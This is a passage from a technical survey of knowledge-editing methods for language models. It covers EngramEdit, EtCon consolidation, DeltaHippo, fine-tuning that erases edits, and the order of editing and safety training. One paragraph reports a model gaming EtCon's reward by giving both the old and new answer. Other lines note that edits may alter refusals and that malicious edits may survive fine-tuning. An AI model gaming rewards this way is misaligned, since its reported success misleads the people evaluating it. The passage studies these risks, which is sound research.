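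The table shows results after 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite, which uses only some of its subnetworks for each token. MoEEdit changes the feed-forward weights of models of this kind.

| Method | New answer | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| MoEEdit | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuning the subject's n-gram embeddings | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
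| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its mean score on six general language tasks. The largest decline was in judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. When the model reasoned step by step, EngramEdit also achieved nearly three times the accuracy of the best alternative on questions that combine several facts.

The remaining errors come mostly from the lookup. About 2% of the test paraphrases activated none of the embeddings edited for their fact, and these accounted for half of all failures on paraphrases. Over 92% of new errors on unrelated questions involved an edited embedding, which is almost by design, since an edited embedding can affect an answer only when the model looks it up.

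### What the separation protects

If a prompt doesn't activate any edit, the model computes exactly what it did before, so its refusals, confidence and handling of instructions stay the same. ROME and MEMIT can't guarantee this, because they change weights that the model uses for every token. With n-gram embeddings, a developer can find the prompts that an edit could affect by checking them for the edited phrases.

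The guarantee doesn't apply when an edit is active. An edited "Space Needle" embedding affects harmful requests about the tower as well as questions about its location. If the phrase appears early in a conversation, attention can carry its effect into later replies. With SERAC, the second model answers the whole prompt, and it may never have had the main model's safety training. The six general tasks in the EngramEdit experiments don't measure refusals, so it is unknown how often an active edit changes whether the model refuses. A regression suite for such a model should also check that the memory stays inactive on prompts the edits shouldn't affect.

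### Moving new facts into the main weights

A side memory grows with every edit, and so does the number of decisions about when to use it. In complementary learning systems, the slow store eventually takes over from the fast one. A few recent language-model systems use the same arrangement.

*Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (2026) is the closest match. It writes surprising inputs to a fast store, and a "sleep" phase replays them into a slow store and empties the fast one. In a test with 50 taught facts, facts survived this transfer even after the conversation was also removed. In *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), the model distills information from its prompt into slower-changing weights and then trains on text it generates itself. *Delta N-gram* (2026) implements only the fast store. An early version with 0.6 billion weights answered questions about all 16 facts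 after writing each one once, compared with 2 of 16 with an empty memory, but it lost this ability when its training switched to raw text.

EtCon also has a consolidation stage, but it moves nothing between stores. Both of its stages change the same model.

The editing stage has the model write out its reasoning for a question, replaces the final answer with the new one, and trains a few feed-forward layers on the result. Training stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.6 times what it was before the edit. In the consolidation stage, the model answers each edited question several times, and reinforcement learning favors its better attempts. The reward depends on whether the answer is right, follows the required format, contains nothing extra and agrees with the reasoning before it.

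Li and colleagues also added this second stage to other editors. The table shows percentages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on zsRE.

| Editor | New answer, before and after consolidation | Unrelated facts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 → 5.2 | 38.6 → 38.4 |
| FT-M | 16.6 → 62.9 | 29.3 → 24.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 18.7 → 50.4 | 6.3 → 5.4 |

Consolidation did little for the unedited model, which produced almost no correct attempts to reinforce. If the new answer has a probability of 0.1%, it appears in a set of eight attempts less than 1% of the time, compared with 57% at a probability of 10%. EtCon's editing stage alone raised success on CounterFact from 0.6% to only 3.3%, but consolidation then raised it to 67.1%. An edit that rarely shows up in the model's answers can therefore still make reinforcement learning possible.

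The reward has to be designed carefully. Without the penalty for extra text, the model learned to earn rewards by, for example, giving both the old and the new answer. Success on CounterFact fell to 56.1%, and success on paraphrases fell from 53.4% to 22.4%.

This kind of consolidation mainly closes the gap that Yang and colleagues found in their realistic tests between storing a fact and using it in ordinary writing. It doesn't rehearse old knowledge, and it can't repair a badly damaged model. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits from QAEdit, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored zero on the edited facts both before and after consolidation. EtCon's own success rate on zsRE also fell, from 73.5% after 1,000 edits to 58.2% after 3,000, although locality stayed between 28% and 32%.

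### Consolidation without replay

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks*, try to protect old knowledge without rehearsing it. Their method, DeltaHippo, trains a model on a series of classification tasks. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B learned 40 kinds of relation between people, organizations and places, divided into eight groups. With ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy on the first group reached 97.5%, then fell to 0% after it learned the second.

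After each task, DeltaHippo runs a "sleep" phase that reads that task's data once more and records which input directions each part of the network used and how strongly. This resembles *C*₀, except that the method gathers it anew for every task and merges it with earlier records. During the next task, a weight change along a recorded direction keeps only the fraction

*f* / (*f* + μλ)

of its size. Here λ is the direction's recorded strength, *f* is a noise level, and μ grows with the amount of earlier training. If λ is nine times *f*, the fraction is 10% after one task (μ = 1) and about 2% after five equal tasks (μ = 5). DeltaHippo also slows changes in directions too weak to record individually, which AlphaEdit treats as free.

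After all eight groups, average accuracy was 37.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, 66.9% when most of the network stayed frozen after the first group, and 77.4% with DeltaHippo. In experiments with a smaller Llama model, rotating the recorded directions while keeping their strengths destroyed performance on the earlier tasks, as did taking steps of the same size in the ordinary direction. The benefit therefore came from the direction in which the weights moved rather than from slower learning.

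An editor that trains with gradient descent can still move weights in protected directions after projecting the gradient away from them, because Adam, the standard training procedure, rescales the step for each weight separately. Kim and Choi therefore constrain both the gradient and the final step. Final accuracy was 9.4 percentage points lower when they constrained only the gradient.

DeltaHippo also compares new examples with records of earlier classes to detect collisions, such as "city of death" learned after "city of residence". In the smaller Llama model, 2.8% of test sentences from such earlier classes were mislabeled as a later near-duplicate, compared with 9.0% to 40.5% under other methods. Model-editing methods have the same problem with facts closely related to an edited one.

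Kim and Choi did not test knowledge edits, and the method would need changes to handle them. Its records for a model with 8 billion weights took up 11 to 12 gigabytes after only eight tasks. More fundamentally, it preserves what the network already does with familiar inputs, but an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris has to change the network's response to a familiar input. The method therefore suits adding new facts better than replacing old ones.

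### Later training can erase edits

Once an edit is in the main weights, later training can disturb it like any other old knowledge. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited several models and then fine-tuned them on commonsense reasoning questions or on questions that require combining facts. The table shows the success rate of 1,000 zsRE edits before and after fine-tuning on commonsense reasoning.

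| Editor and model | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.10 | 84.53 | 98.74 |
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | 77.85 | 43.51 | 81.22 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 99.31 | 84.74 | 98.98 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 93.13 | 54.52 | 24.74 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama2-7B | 93.23 | 50.45 | 24.36 |

Even an unedited GPT-J scored about 26% in the MEMIT tests, so a score near 24% may mean that hardly any edits survived. But full fine-tuning left GPT-J's edits almost untouched, so developers can't rely on later training either to preserve good edits or to remove malicious ones. When fine-tuning erases an edit, the model doesn't always return to its original answer. One edit replaced Paris with Philadelphia as the city where the engraver Laurent Cars worked, and after fine-tuning the model answered London.

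Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because fine-tuning can overwrite the null space without affecting the training data. The interference formula makes this doubtful, since gradients have no component in directions that the data don't use. It seems more likely that Adam spreads changes into those directions, or that changes in earlier layers shift the keys. AlphaEdit relies on only a small part of each key, so even a slight shift could change the output considerably.

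### Which should come first?

If safety training comes after editing, it may erase edits, although Cheng and colleagues didn't test that kind of training. If editing comes last, safety training can't erase the edits, but they may have weakened the behavior it produced. EtCon's consolidation stage adds another risk because its reward covers only the edited questions and doesn't measure refusals.

A reasonable order is to finish general and safety training first, then edit, then consolidate with some refusals and harmless requests mixed in, and then run the regression suite. Developers should keep the list of edits outside the model so they can reapply them after any later training. Starting each time from a freshly trained model also limits how many edits accumulate.

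Side memories also need checking after later training. GRACE compares internal vectors with stored keys, and fine-tuning changes those vectors, so a key may no longer match the prompt it was made from. An n-gram lookup depends only on the text, so it still finds the right embedding, but the retrained network may respond to that embedding differently.

Only some edits should move into the main weights. When Cai and colleagues switched off a fact's embedding updates, the model lost that edit almost as completely as if they had switched off all the updates. Switching off the same number of random updates had no effect. Withdrawing an edit from the main weights takes another edit, and in tests by Gu, Huang and colleagues, restoring earlier answers worked less well than inserting them. Facts that are likely to change again, such as who holds an office, therefore belong in the side memory. *Delta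 N-gram* proposes a similar division, in which only stable, general information moves into the shared weights and specific content stays where it was written.
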